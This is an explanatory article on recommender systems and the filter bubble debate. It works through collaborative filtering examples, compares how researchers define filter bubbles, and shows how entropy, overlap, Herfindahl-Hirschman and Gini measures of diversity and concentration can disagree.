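# Filter bubbles and taste similarity in recommender systems: whether like-minded recommendation narrows what people see

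## How recommender systems use like-minded people

A recommender system is software that selects or ranks items for a person, usually from records of past behaviour. Shops use them to suggest products, streaming services to suggest films and songs, and social networks to decide which posts go at the top of a feed. Many of these systems find people whose past choices resemble a given person's and recommend what those people liked. Almost since the technique was invented, people have worried that somebody who receives only what similar people like may see little of anything else. This outcome is popularly called a *filter bubble*, a narrowing of what a person sees that results from a system's personalised selection, though researchers use several rival definitions.

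Recommender systems are needed because there is far too much for anyone to look at. In early 1994, Usenet, a worldwide set of text discussion boards, had more than 8,000 boards and carried over 100 megabytes of messages a day. Readers complained that they had to sift through piles of articles to find a few good ones, and because tastes differ, no single editor could do this for everyone. *GroupLens* (Resnick, Iacovou and colleagues, 1994) offered a remedy that became the model for the field. Readers would rate articles from 1 to 5, and a server would use the ratings to predict how much each of the other readers would like them.

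### Collaborative filtering, step by step

*Collaborative filtering* recommends to a person what people with similar records of choices or ratings have liked. The developers of Tapestry, an earlier mail and news filter, coined the term. The method assumes that people who agreed before will probably agree again. In *Recommending and Evaluating Choices in a Virtual Community of Use*, Hill, Stead and colleagues compared it to the everyday strategy of using like-minded people as "filters and guides" when one has no experience of one's own.

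In this invented example, four people have rated films from a set of five on a scale of 1 to 5. Ana has not yet seen two of the films.

| | Thriller | Musical | Western | Documentary | Comedy | Correlation with Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 1 | 3 | – | – | |
| Ben | 5 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| Chloe | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | −0.87 |
| Dev | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The system begins by comparing records. It takes only the films that both people have rated, and asks whether they tend to go above and below their own averages on the same ones. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 (opposite tastes) to 1 (matching tastes):

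$$s_{uv}=\frac{\sum_{\alpha}(r_{u\alpha}-\bar r_u)(r_{v\alpha}-\bar r_v)}{\sqrt{\sum_{\alpha}(r_{u\alpha}-\bar r_u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{\alpha}(r_{v\alpha}-\bar r_v)^2}}$$

Here $r_{u\alpha}$ is person $u$'s rating of film $\alpha$ and $\bar r_u$ is that person's average. Everyone in the table averages 3, so Ana's three ratings differ from her average by +2, −2 and 0, and Ben's differ from his by +2, −1 and −1. Multiplying the paired differences and adding the products gives 6. Dividing this by $\sqrt{8}\times\sqrt{6}$, about 6.93, gives 0.87.

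Ben is the most similar user, Ben loved the documentary and hated the comedy, and so Ana gets the documentary. That is the whole method in its crudest form. A fuller version lets everybody vote, with the correlations as weights:

$$\tilde r_{u\alpha}=\bar r_u+\frac{\sum_v s_{uv}\,(r_{v\alpha}-\bar r_v)}{\sum_v |s_{uv}|}$$

Ana's predicted rating is 3 + (0.87 × 2 + 0.87 × 1) / 1.73, or 4.5, for the documentary and 1.5 for the comedy. Chloe's low rating of the documentary raises the prediction because she and Ana usually disagree, and Dev's ratings have no effect.

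This calculation ignores what the films are about, so the system recommends a documentary to Ana even though she has no record of watching one. People with similar tastes can lead her to items unlike those she already knows. Resnick and colleagues made much the same point about American football. If fans of the Buffalo Bills and the Dallas Cowboys split into separate boards, neither group sees the other's articles, but on a shared board with ratings, a good article by a Bills fan can still reach Cowboys fans. But the system can only recommend films to Ana that Ben and the others have already found. If Ben watches only thrillers and documentaries, those are the only kinds of film she can get through him.

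Three shared films are also very little evidence of shared taste. In *Recommender Systems*, a review of the field, Lü, Medo and colleagues (2012) describe a standard correction for this. If two people have fewer than some minimum number of items in common, their correlation is shrunk in proportion to the overlap. With a minimum of 30, Ben's 0.87 would fall to about 0.09. The basic assumption can also fail. An early study of five people reading newswire stories found hardly any correlation between their preferences. Resnick and colleagues replied that five people may be too few to contain a good match. They added that two people may agree about technical articles but not about jokes, so GroupLens kept a separate table of ratings for each board.

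Often a system has only purchases or clicks, in which case it can count overlaps instead of using ratings. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, illustrate this with a man named Joe and the users who liked the same films as he did. All of those users also liked *Saving Private Ryan*, so it is the first film recommended to Joe. Two of them liked *Dune*, so it is recommended next.

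Content-based recommendation, by contrast, recommends items with features similar to those of items the person already liked. The radio service Pandora, for example, matches songs on hundreds of musical traits scored by trained analysts. Popularity-based recommendation shows everybody whatever most people like. Of the two films Ana has not seen, it would recommend the comedy, which averages 3.3 against the documentary's 2.7. Most large services mix all of these methods.

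### What current systems do instead

Very few large services now look up individual users with similar tastes to make recommendations. They moved away from this method in stages, and each stage made the link between a person and like-minded users harder to see.

Matrix factorisation replaced the search for neighbours with a short list of numbers for each person and each item, typically 20 to 100 of them. One number might turn out to track how serious a film is, another how much action it has, though nobody chooses these meanings in advance and some of the numbers have no obvious meaning at all. The predicted rating is

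$$\hat r_{ui}=\mu+b_i+b_u+q_i^{\top}p_u$$

where $\mu$ is the average of all ratings, $b_i$ and $b_u$ correct for films that everybody likes and people who grumble about everything, and $q_i^{\top}p_u$ measures how well film $i$'s numbers fit person $u$'s. Koren and colleagues work through the corrections for Joe and *Titanic*: an average of 3.7 stars, plus 0.5 because *Titanic* is better liked than most films, minus 0.3 because Joe is a harsh critic, makes 3.9 before Joe's particular tastes come into it. A computer finds all the numbers at once, by adjusting them until the predictions come close to the known ratings. Two people with similar ratings end up with similar numbers, and therefore with similar recommendations. Ben still affects what Ana sees, but by way of the film's numbers, which Ben's ratings helped to set.

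Neural networks go further by taking in a person's history as a sequence. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the model behind most of the feed on LinkedIn, a professional network with 1.2 billion members. The model takes in up to 1,000 recent posts from a member's feed, each followed by a record of whether the member lingered, liked, commented, shared or did nothing. It then predicts the probability of each action for every new candidate post. The model uses one set of learned parameters for all members, and training adjusts them so that, for any given history, its predictions match what members did next. A prediction for Ana therefore draws on what people with similar histories did next, though the program never identifies those people.

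This dependence is looser than the one in the table because the system also uses other information. LinkedIn's engineers dropped about 80% of the previous model's hand-built inputs without loss, but they had to keep the measures of a post's popularity, because one member's history doesn't show how a new post is doing with everyone else. They also feed in a summary of the member's profile, which helps most with people who have done very little on the site.

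The "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter, has a similar design. According to the description that X (2026) published with its code, one network turns a person's history of likes, replies and shares into a list of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the person's. This uses the same multiplication as matrix factorisation, but the person's numbers are computed from their history rather than fixed. A second model then estimates the chance of fifteen different reactions, from a like to a block, and a weighted sum of those chances sets the order. The system also marks down repeated posts by the same author, which adds a little variety. When the code first appeared in January 2026, Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* noted that the training data was missing and that the weights, which determine how much each reaction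 counts, apparently were too.

In *generative recommendation*, a recent development, each item gets a short code, and the model produces the code of the next item much as a language model produces the next word. The codes usually come from the item's content, so similar items have codes that begin alike, as *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) explains. This helps with new items that nobody has tried yet. But *Semantics Meet Signals* (2025) notes that content alone lacks the precision that comes from user behaviour. *Restoring Collaborative Signals in Semantic-ID Generative Recommendation via Personalized Natural Language* (2026) tries to bring back this information about like-minded people by adding records of which items the same people view to the model's decision.

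### Taste similarity, homophily and influence

*Taste similarity* is how much two people agree in their judgements of items. It is estimated from items both have judged, as with the 0.87 between Ana and Ben. *Taste homophily* is the tendency of people with similar tastes to become connected, whether they find each other or a system connects them. Collaborative filtering produces taste homophily by design, since it links Ana to Ben only because their ratings match.

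In social influence, two people form a link first and then one person's taste moves towards the other's, whereas in homophily the shared taste comes first. Two friends who both love westerns may have met at a western film club, or one may have developed the taste after years of watching them with the other. Data on who is connected to whom and who likes what at a single moment would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a record of the order of events.

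Recommender systems let users influence each other's tastes without knowing it. Much of ordinary social influence depends on knowing whose opinion it is, but GroupLens readers did not need to know whose ratings lay behind a prediction, and ratings under a pseudonym worked just as well as signed ones. Ana cannot be trying to impress Ben, but if Ana watches the documentary, enjoys it and develops a taste for documentaries, Ben has still changed Ana's taste. Homophily linked them, and that link allowed Ben to influence Ana. (Models of the process call Ben the *leader* and Ana the *follower*.) So when two users of a service have very similar tastes, the system may have found the similarity or helped to create it.

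### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

In 1994, Resnick and colleagues, the inventors of collaborative filtering, asked whether the global village would split into isolated groups if readers followed only a few people with common interests. They thought some division was inevitable and even desirable because there was so much news. They also expected people to belong to several groups at once, so the best ideas would still spread between groups.

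A year later Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of the MIT Media Lab, popularised the idea of a personalised newspaper, the "Daily Me". In *Being Digital* (1995) he imagined a software agent that would go through every newspaper and broadcast in the world and compile a summary for one reader, a paper "printed in an edition of one" (quoted by Elon University). He saw this as a benefit, but did not think people would want it all the time. He also imagined a "Daily Us" and a knob for turning personalisation up or down. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson were less optimistic in *Electronic Communities* (1996). They argued that better search and screening could bring people together, but could also let them screen out contact they liked less, which the paper's subtitle calls "cyberbalkanization".

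In *Republic.com* (2001), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein treated the Daily Me, a perfectly personal newspaper, as a political problem. Harvard Magazine's *The Internet* reports his argument that democracy needs not only free speech but also encounters with ideas that people did not choose and may dislike, and experiences that a whole society shares. Newspapers and broadcasters used to supply both of these, which the Daily Me would not. The danger was the *echo chamber*, a group whose members mostly hear one another's shared views. In this account, readers mainly isolate themselves. Chander's review of the book, *Whose Republic?*, describes the concern as insularity that technology permits, with people limiting their own encounters to the familiar. Researchers call this *selective exposure*, a person's own choice of agreeable or familiar material. By the time of the revised edition, Sunstein's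 worries included Amazon's personalised selections and Netflix's film suggestions, according to Roll Call's *Author Refines, Revises ‘Republic.com’* (2007). Software does much of the choosing in those cases.

In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the internet activist Eli Pariser argued that search engines and social networks silently edit what each person sees, based on their past clicks, so people do not know what they are missing and never decided to miss it. His best-known illustration came from two friends who searched Google for "Egypt" during the revolution there. One got prominent links about the uprising, while the other's first page had none. The journalist Jacob Weisberg, writing in *Slate* the same year, had five people with different politics run the same searches and found only minor differences. Pariser's example is striking, but both it and Weisberg's test are rather weak evidence.

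Neither test could have settled much, because a difference between two people's results does not show that either person's view has narrowed. Two readers can get entirely different pages that are equally varied. Ana's seeing only a tiny fraction of all films does not show narrowing either, since that is true however the films are selected. Whether Ben narrowed Ana's choices depends on what she would have watched without him. It might have been the popular comedy, or a film that a newspaper critic chose for everybody. It might well have been another thriller, in which case Ben widened her choices.

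To find out whether selection by similarity narrows what a person sees, researchers need to compare what that person sees with what they would otherwise see. Many studies lack such a comparison. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) sorted 144 articles partly on this basis, separating studies that only observe people using a platform from those that compare people who receive a given kind of recommendation with people who do not. With observation alone, it is hard to distinguish the system's effect from the person's own habits.

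## What counts as a filter bubble

To compare what Ana sees with what she would otherwise have seen, a researcher has to choose whether to measure the films the service shows her, the films she watches, the films she ends up liking, or how much her films overlap with everybody else's. Researchers have used all four to look for filter bubbles, and the confusion goes back to the book that made the term famous.

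### Pariser's several worries

Pariser, in *Cause for Concern*, an extract from *The Filter Bubble*, defines the bubble as "a unique universe of information for each of us". Online filters build it from what a person has done and what similar people like, which is collaborative filtering, though he doesn't call it that. He thought three things about the bubble were new. Each person is alone in it, whereas people who watch a golf channel have golf in common. It is invisible, because people cannot see what a site has assumed about them. Nobody decides to enter it, whereas anyone who turns on Fox News knows roughly what slant to expect.

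The idea that each person is alone in their filter bubble fits rather badly with collaborative filtering. Dahlgren (2021) points out in *A critical review of filter bubbles and a comparison with selective exposure* that the method pools the behaviour of many users. For example, if Ana gets a documentary because Ben liked it, the two of them now have a film in common. Her list as a whole may be unique even though other users share the films on it.

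None of these features requires a narrow view. A feed that ranged from opera to rugby could still be unique, invisible and unchosen. Narrowness is part of the harms Pariser predicted. In *Are We Studying the Same Filter Bubble?*, Albert, Leysen and colleagues (2026) pick out passages in which he warns that people will lose the chance encounters that teach them something new, that they will hear their own ideas played back (he calls this "autopropaganda"), and that sex, power and gossip will crowd out everything else. When Pariser responded to a study of Facebook in 2015, in a piece that Gizmodo carried, he left out chance discovery and said the book had really been about two concerns: algorithms help people surround themselves with media that support their beliefs, and they push down news about important social topics.

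These harms need not occur together. Somebody whose feed is all celebrity gossip may get a surprise every day and never see a political opinion. A left-wing reader may discover new subjects through left-wing articles that confirm her views. A music service can keep a listener from many discoveries without reinforcing any belief, since most songs don't argue for anything. Evidence for one harm is therefore weak evidence for the others. Dahlgren collected eleven effects on individuals that Pariser predicted, from overconfidence to reduced creativity, and asked whether a filter bubble requires all of them or just one, which Pariser's book does not specify.

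### Who does the selecting

A cleaner way to define the terms is by who makes the selection. Zuiderveen Borgesius, Trilling and colleagues (2016), in *Should we worry about filter bubbles?*, separate *self-selected* personalisation, where people choose what they get, from *pre-selected* personalisation, where a website or advertiser chooses for them, often without their knowledge. Selective exposure comes from self-selection, such as Ana typing "thriller" into the search box, while a filter bubble comes from pre-selection, such as the software showing her a row of thrillers when she opens the service.

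Selection by the user and selection by the software can overlap. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues note that some people know Facebook curates their feed and open it for that reason, so they have chosen the pre-selection. Pariser's claim that nobody chooses to enter the bubble is therefore true of some users and false of others. What the software selects may also depend on what the user has chosen before. In an interview with the New Statesman, Pariser complained that Facebook had stopped showing him updates from his conservative friends, whereas on Twitter, he said, "I get to choose". Twitter, now X, has since added a personalised feed of its own. But if Facebook dropped those friends because Pariser seldom clicked on their updates, both he and the software contributed to the selection.

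A filter bubble, unlike an echo chamber, does not need a group. A film service could narrow Ana's choices even if she never communicated with another user. Bruns (2019), in *Filter bubble*, distinguishes the two differently. In his definitions, an echo chamber forms when people choose to connect mainly with each other and exclude outsiders, for example by following only one another on Twitter. A filter bubble forms when they choose to *communicate* mainly with each other and exclude outsiders, for example in comments. These definitions suit social media, which is Bruns's subject, but work badly for films or music. Under them, a service whose users never talk to each other could not produce a filter bubble, even if it showed each user only one film.

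Bruns is right that exclusion matters, though. Seeking out agreeable material is different from avoiding disagreeable material, and Dahlgren argues that people often do the first but seldom the second. In pooled results from earlier research, people preferred agreeable over challenging information by an average of 0.36 standard deviations, a modest tilt. The evidence that people actively avoid challenging information is much weaker.

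Dahlgren also separates two levels at which people discuss filter bubbles. At the technological level, a person's choices affect what the software recommends next, and the range may shrink. At the societal level, whole populations lose sight of opposing views and politics becomes more polarised. Michiels, Leysen and colleagues (2022), in *What Are Filter Bubbles Really?*, define only the technological level. Their definition, as quoted in *Change Your Perspective, Widen Your Worldview!* (2025), is a decrease over time in the diversity of a user's recommendations, in any dimension, that results from the choices of "different recommendation stakeholders". These stakeholders include the company that runs the service and its editors.

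This definition concerns only what the service recommends, so it makes no difference whether Ana watches any of it. It requires a decrease in diversity, so a service that has been narrow since she joined does not count. A decrease on any dimension is enough, which makes this requirement easy to meet. If Ana's recommendations come to include films from five more countries but lose everything made before 1980, she is in a bubble with respect to the age of films. The requirement about causes is harder to meet, because a fall in diversity could come from Ana's own clicks or from a shrinking catalogue. To rule these out, a researcher again needs to know what she would have seen under a different system.

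### What people see, do and prefer

Albert and colleagues instead looked at what researchers had measured. They searched four databases for work on filter bubbles and personalisation, narrowed 626 distinct papers to 116 relevant ones, and analysed 40 of these in rounds of ten, until further papers added nothing new. They chose papers to cover the variety in the field, so their sample cannot show how common each approach is. Researchers in these studies looked for the bubble in three places.

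Some studies look at what the system shows. *How should we measure filter bubbles?* (2023), for example, tracks the variety of articles that two news sites recommended to their readers. Others look at what users do with the recommendations. In *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) simulated a population of users and measured the range of items each one consumed. Still others look at what users come to prefer. Gausen and colleagues, for example, compared how four algorithms affected users' preferences. Some studies look at more than one of these.

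A study can find narrowing in one of these places and none in the others. Suppose the service shows Ana only thrillers, but she ignores them and finds documentaries through the search box. Her home screen has narrowed, but what she watches has not. Now suppose the home screen stays varied and she clicks only on the thrillers. Her viewing has narrowed through her own choices, which is selective exposure. A researcher who has only her viewing history can't distinguish this from a case where the service offered her only thrillers, which might be a filter bubble.

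She may also watch thrillers for a month because they are what is on offer, and still like musicals as much as before. Dahlgren insists on this distinction between choices and preferences. Somebody may pick a film about journalism for its actors, and an atheist may visit a religious website to collect counterarguments. A recommender system records the choice and has to infer the reason. So narrower viewing does not prove narrower taste, and a study that infers people's preferences from their clicks assumes that clicks reflect preferences, which it needs to test.

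A study's method often determines which kind of narrowing it can find. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, describe studies in which researchers program a bot to watch one type of video on YouTube or TikTok and find that the site then recommends more of it. These studies provide evidence about what the system shows, but studying behaviour requires people, because a bot has no tastes that could change and may stick to one type of video more consistently than any person would. Albert and colleagues cite an experiment by Bharadhwaj and Srivastava that compared people's browsing when each new browser tab showed recommendations with their browsing when it was blank, a comparison that many studies lack.

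Stray and colleagues use nearly the same division (what a system shows, what people engage with and what they think) but concentrate on the links between the three. In a full feedback loop, a person's clicks change the recommendations, the recommendations change what the person thinks, and that changes what they click. They find some evidence for each link, but the effects tend to be small, and the studies measure different things. If one study measures the political slant of recommended videos and another measures how often people watch a cable channel, their results cannot be combined as evidence of a full loop.

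They also argue that narrowing is interesting only if it changes what people think. That condition is reasonable for the worry about autopropaganda but seems too strict for the loss of chance discovery. If Ana never hears of a documentary she would have loved, she has lost something even though her opinions and tastes have not changed.

Whether a change in preferences counts as a filter bubble depends on its cause. Albert and colleagues note that selective exposure, echo chambers and filter bubbles can all leave people more attached to what they already liked. They use "filter bubble" when the system is the main cause, and the other two terms when users are. Researchers therefore can't identify which occurred from a survey finding that preferences have hardened.

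### Four cases

The table applies three definitions of a filter bubble to four cases. The definitions are Pariser's unique universe, Michiels and colleagues' decrease in diversity, and a measure from Anwar and colleagues that compares people with each other. This measure divides *between-user diversity*, how much people's average choices differ, by *within-user diversity*, how varied each person's own choices are. A high ratio means a strong filter bubble. If what each person sees and chooses shrinks to a single subject, different for each person, that is a filter bubble under all three definitions. In less extreme cases, the definitions give different results.

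| Case | Does each person get a unique selection? | Have a person's recommendations become less varied? | Do people differ a lot, relative to the variety in each person's choices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jazz lover wants only jazz and gets only jazz | Possibly | Yes, if they used to include other music | Yes, if other listeners keep to other kinds of music |
| Two people have broad feeds that share nothing | Yes | No, if both feeds were always this broad | No, if both feeds cover the same subjects |
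| A whole population gets the same ten hits | No | Yes, if they used to be more varied | No |
| A person has a narrow feed on one site and a broad diet overall | Possibly | Yes, if that site's feed used to be broader | It depends on whether researchers count the other sites |

If a jazz lover asked for jazz when she signed up and has been recommended nothing else since, her recommendations never narrowed. If the service began with a mixture and dropped other genres as she skipped them, her recommendations did narrow, and Michiels and colleagues would call this a filter bubble if the service's choices caused the narrowing. She might end up with the same playlist in both cases and be equally pleased with it. If she would have played only jazz anyway, the service has changed what it offers her but not what she listens to. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues raise this possibility for news, where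 software may simply anticipate choices that readers would have made themselves.

The case assumes, perhaps wrongly, that she wants only jazz. The service records what she plays, but she may use it only at work, where jazz is the only music she can concentrate to. Or she may also have loved soul until she spent a year hearing nothing but jazz. The system would then have narrowed her preferences, and the fact that she is content now would not be evidence against that. A researcher would need to know what she liked before she joined.

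Suppose two people both get politics, sport, science and cooking, but from different publishers, so they never see the same article. Neither has a narrow view of the world, but they may lack the shared experience that Sunstein thought a democracy needs. Michiels and colleagues' definition cannot detect this loss because it applies to one user at a time. Anwar and colleagues' measure does compare users, but by the average genre of what they consume, so these two would score as nearly identical. Whether they share anything depends on whether sharing means reading the same articles or following the same events. Two neighbours who took different newspapers in 1990 may not have read any of the same articles, but they would have known about the same election.

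In the case of the ten hits, people see less than in any of the other cases, and they all see the same thing. Anwar and colleagues call this *homogenisation*, in which people with different tastes consume similar items, and they count it as a weak filter bubble. But they point out that two earlier studies, by Nguyen and colleagues and by Aridor and colleagues, measured the filter bubble by how concentrated each person's own consumption was. By that standard, if the ten hits sound much alike, the entire population is in a strong filter bubble.

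A finding that a system "reduces filter bubbles" does not mean that anybody sees a wider range of things. In simulations by Anwar and colleagues, recommendations based on past consumption weakened the filter bubble only by drawing everybody towards the same blockbusters, while the variety in each person's choices hardly changed. A chart that is the same for everyone is not personalised, so it is not a filter bubble if personalised selection has to be the cause. Michiels and colleagues' wording, however, mentions the choices of stakeholders but not personalisation, so read literally it would apply to a company that replaced varied recommendations with a top ten.

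A person may see a narrow range of content on one site but a broad range across all the media they use. A researcher who has data only from that site will find a bubble, while a researcher who follows the person across all media will not. Dahlgren points out that someone who meets no challenging political views on one site can still meet them on another. According to Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, people who use a lot of partisan media also tend to use more mainstream news than average. For political opinions, then, it seems right to measure all the media a person uses. But other sources can make up for a narrow one only if they cover the same kind of content. Reading a broad range of news does not help a listener who finds all her new music through one narrow streaming service.

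### Whether to keep the term

Bruns thinks researchers would do better without the term "filter bubble". His first complaint is that Pariser never properly defined it and built the idea on anecdotes, such as two friends who got different results when they searched for "BP" during the 2010 oil spill. Researchers had to supply their own definitions, so one study can report clear evidence of filter bubbles and another the opposite without either having made a mistake. Stray and colleagues, who would also drop the term, list five definitions and three numerical measures, and hardly any two of them concern the same thing.

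Dahlgren adds that the vagueness protects the idea from criticism. Its supporters can make the bold claim that personalisation is polarising society and, when somebody challenges it, fall back on the claim that two people get different search results. The latter is true but trivial, and once they have defended it they can go back to the bold one. (Philosophers call this a motte-and-bailey argument, after a castle with a pleasant courtyard and a tower to retreat to.)

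Bruns also objects that the term draws attention away from people's own choices and from the social causes of political division. He argues that the most important filter is in people's heads. Hyperpartisan readers often see mainstream news, but they read it as further proof of what their opponents are like. He suspects that the idea survives partly because it is convenient, for example by letting politicians blame an algorithm rather than ask why voters stopped listening to them.

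Michiels and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same confusion. They argue that researchers need a definition they can check against data to find out whether filter bubbles exist, on which platforms and from what causes. *How should we measure filter bubbles?* applies such a definition to the two news sites. The variety of topics in a reader's recommendations fell slightly in the first weeks after sign-up, and there was no evidence of a fall in political variety. Either result could have gone the other way, so the claim that these sites create filter bubbles was at least testable.

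That is a good answer to the charge of vagueness, but it does not settle how much narrowing is enough to count as a filter bubble. Bruns's definitions require people to exclude outsiders, and very few people cut themselves off so thoroughly, so he can fairly say that filter bubbles are rare. Anwar and colleagues treat the bubble as a matter of degree. A slight fall in the variety of topics would count as a bubble for Michiels and colleagues but not for Bruns, even if they agreed on all the facts.

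The reply answers the complaint about attention less well. A definition that specifies the cause should make researchers separate the system's role from the user's, but Albert and colleagues found that studies of all three kinds mostly treat the algorithm as the cause. Far fewer examine the page layout, the available items or the people who intervene in what the system recommends.

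## How narrowness is measured

Researchers measure within-user diversity (the variety in one person's choices), between-user diversity (the differences between people's choices), and often *concentration* (how much of the whole population's consumption goes to a few items). These measures can move in opposite directions, so a study that reports only one may mislead readers about the others.

### Three formulas and four listeners

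A common measure of within-user diversity is entropy. The researcher sorts items into categories, works out the share $p_u(c)$ of person $u$'s items that falls in each category $c$, and calculates

$$H_u=-\sum_c p_u(c)\log_2 p_u(c)$$

If everything Ana watches is a thriller, her entropy is 0 bits. An even split between two genres gives 1 bit, and an even split between four gives 2. Uneven splits score lower than even splits between the same number of genres, so nine thrillers and one musical give about 0.47 bits. Entropy treats all categories as equally different, so thrillers and crime dramas score the same as thrillers and cookery programmes in the same proportions. When researchers can measure how different two items are, they sometimes use the average distance between all pairs of a person's items instead.

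For between-user diversity, one can take two people, $u$ and $v$, and add up the smaller of their two shares in each category:

$$O_{uv}=\sum_c \min\bigl(p_u(c),\,p_v(c)\bigr)$$

The overlap between two users is 0 if they have no category in common and 1 if they divide their time among categories identically. High overlap means low between-user diversity.

Concentration needs only the totals. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms dominate a market, is the sum of squared shares:

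$$\mathrm{HHI}=\sum_c s_c^2$$

Here $s_c$ is category $c$'s share of total consumption across all users. The index is 1 if one category has all the consumption, and 1 divided by the number of categories if all categories have equal shares.

Suppose four people each play four tracks. One plays only jazz, one only metal, one only folk and one only soul. A recommender then recommends reggae to all of them, and each plays two tracks from their original genre and two reggae tracks.

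| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of each person's listening | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Overlap between any two people | 0 | 0.5 |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index over genres | 0.25 | 0.3125 |

At first each of the four genres has a quarter of the 16 plays, so the sum of the squared shares is 4 × 0.25², or 0.25. Afterwards reggae has half the plays and each of the other genres has an eighth, so the sum rises to 0.5² + 4 × 0.125², or 0.3125. Each person now listens to a wider range of genres, but people's listening is more alike.

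If the four listeners later gave up reggae and returned to their old genres, the index would fall back to 0.25. A researcher who had only the total plays, and not each person's records, would report that listening had become more diverse, when everyone's range had halved. The index would also be 0.25 if all four people divided their plays equally among jazz, metal, folk and soul, even though each person would then have an entropy of 2 bits.

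The result also depends on the formula. Many studies measure overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of things two people share divided by the number that either of them has. Any two of the listeners end up sharing one genre out of three, so their Jaccard similarity over genres is a third, not a half. A researcher who measured the whole population's listening by entropy instead of the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would find no change. Entropy is 2 bits both before and after, because the arrival of a fifth genre raises it by exactly as much as reggae's dominance lowers it.

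The ratio that Anwar and colleagues use to measure the filter bubble combines the first two kinds of diversity. They place every genre at a point on a line and calculate

$$\text{filter bubble effect}=\frac{\operatorname{Var}_u(\mu_u)}{\operatorname{E}_u(\sigma_u^2)}$$

where $\mu_u$ is the average position of the items person $u$ consumes and $\sigma_u^2$ is how widely those items spread around it. The averages can mislead. Somebody who plays only the two extremes has the same average as somebody who plays only the middle, so two people with nothing in common can count as alike.

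### Wider choices and more concentrated sales

In the example, the recommender happened to suggest reggae to everyone. Fleder and Hosanagar (2009), in *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, showed how collaborative filtering can produce the same pattern by itself. At the time, people disagreed about whether recommenders would lead customers from hits to niche products or make the hits bigger.

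Their first model has only two products, white and black. Customers with similar tastes arrive one at a time and each buys one product. Without recommendations, each would choose white with probability $p$. The recommender suggests whichever product the group has bought more often so far, and with probability $r$ the customer accepts the suggestion. The chance that the next customer buys white is therefore

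$$p(1-r)+r \ \text{ if white is ahead,}\qquad p(1-r)\ \text{ if white is behind.}$$

If $p=0.7$ and $r=0.5$, white would end up with 70% of sales without a recommender. With one, each customer buys white with probability 0.85 when it is ahead and 0.35 when it is behind, and its share eventually settles at one of these two values. White ends up ahead about 73% of the time. In the other 27%, black gets ahead through a few early purchases and stays there, though most customers would have preferred white. On average, the final share is about 30 percentage points from an even split, compared with 20 without the recommender. If customers follow recommendations more often and their preference for white is weaker ($r=0.75$, $p=0.55$), the winning product gets more than 85% of sales, and early luck strongly affects which one wins.

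This model can't show how varied each person's purchases are, so Fleder and Hosanagar also ran a simulation with 50 customers and 50 products. Each customer and product was a point on a map, and customers liked nearby products best. At the start, customers knew mostly the mainstream products in the middle, plus a few close to their own tastes. A recommendation made a customer permanently aware of a product and more likely to buy it on that occasion. Customers could buy the same product repeatedly, as people replay songs. On each of 1,000 different maps, they shopped for 200 rounds without recommendations and 200 with them.

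One recommender found the customers with the most similar purchases and suggested whatever they had bought most. Another divided each product's sales in that group by its sales to everybody, to avoid repeatedly suggesting obvious hits. People in the industry had told Fleder and Hosanagar that this adjustment was common.

They measured concentration by the Gini coefficient, best known as a measure of income inequality:

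$$G=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j |s_i-s_j|}{2n^2\bar s}$$

Here $s_i$ is the sales of product $i$, $n$ is the number of products and $\bar s$ is their average sales. The measure is 0 if all products sell equally and close to 1 if a handful account for nearly all sales.

| | Different products bought per person | Gini coefficient of sales |
|---|---|---|
| No recommender | 1.67 | 0.72 |
| Basic collaborative filtering | 1.47 | 0.81 |
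| Collaborative filtering that marks down popular products | 1.83 | 0.74 |

The basic version narrowed people's choices and concentrated sales. With the version that gave popular products less weight, people bought a wider range of things, yet sales still became more concentrated, as with the four listeners. The products customers discovered were new to them, but similar customers had already bought them. A product with hardly any sales was unlikely to be recommended, even to someone it might have suited well, while some moderate sellers became hits.

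The rise in the Gini coefficient from 0.72 to 0.74 is small, and the coefficient fell in 17% of the runs. It also fell when recommendations only informed customers without making them more likely to buy on the spot, and when customers had a very strong desire for variety. So the simulation shows that individual variety and concentration can rise together, but not how often they do in real shops.

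### Compared with what?

Fleder and Hosanagar also tried a list of the five best-selling products, the same for everyone. It produced a Gini coefficient of 0.85, higher than either form of collaborative filtering did. A shop that replaced its best-seller list with collaborative filtering would therefore spread its sales more evenly across products, while a shop that had recommended nothing would concentrate them by adopting it. The measured effect of the same software on the same customers depends on the *baseline*, the situation with which the researcher compares the recommender.

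A setting without a recommender is easy to simulate but hard to find in real life. A service with thousands of films has to put something on its first screen, and if software doesn't choose the films, an editor will, or they will be listed alphabetically or by release date. In the simulation, too, customers without recommendations mostly knew the mainstream products, a pattern that Fleder and Hosanagar attribute to mass advertising.

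On social media, the usual alternative is a chronological feed, which shows the latest posts from the accounts a person follows. Its variety depends on which accounts those are. If Ana follows only people who agree with her, a ranked feed that adds posts by strangers may well look more varied. If she follows a wide range of people, a ranked feed that puts her favourites at the top may narrow what she sees. The service may also have suggested some of the accounts she follows, in which case it has influenced the chronological feed too.

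Companies often compare a new recommender with an older one. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) did this with 8.5 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days, and found that improving the recommender moved viewing from the most popular titles towards moderately popular ones. Both groups of subscribers had personalised recommendations, so the experiment measures the effect of improving personalisation, which may differ from the effect of introducing it.

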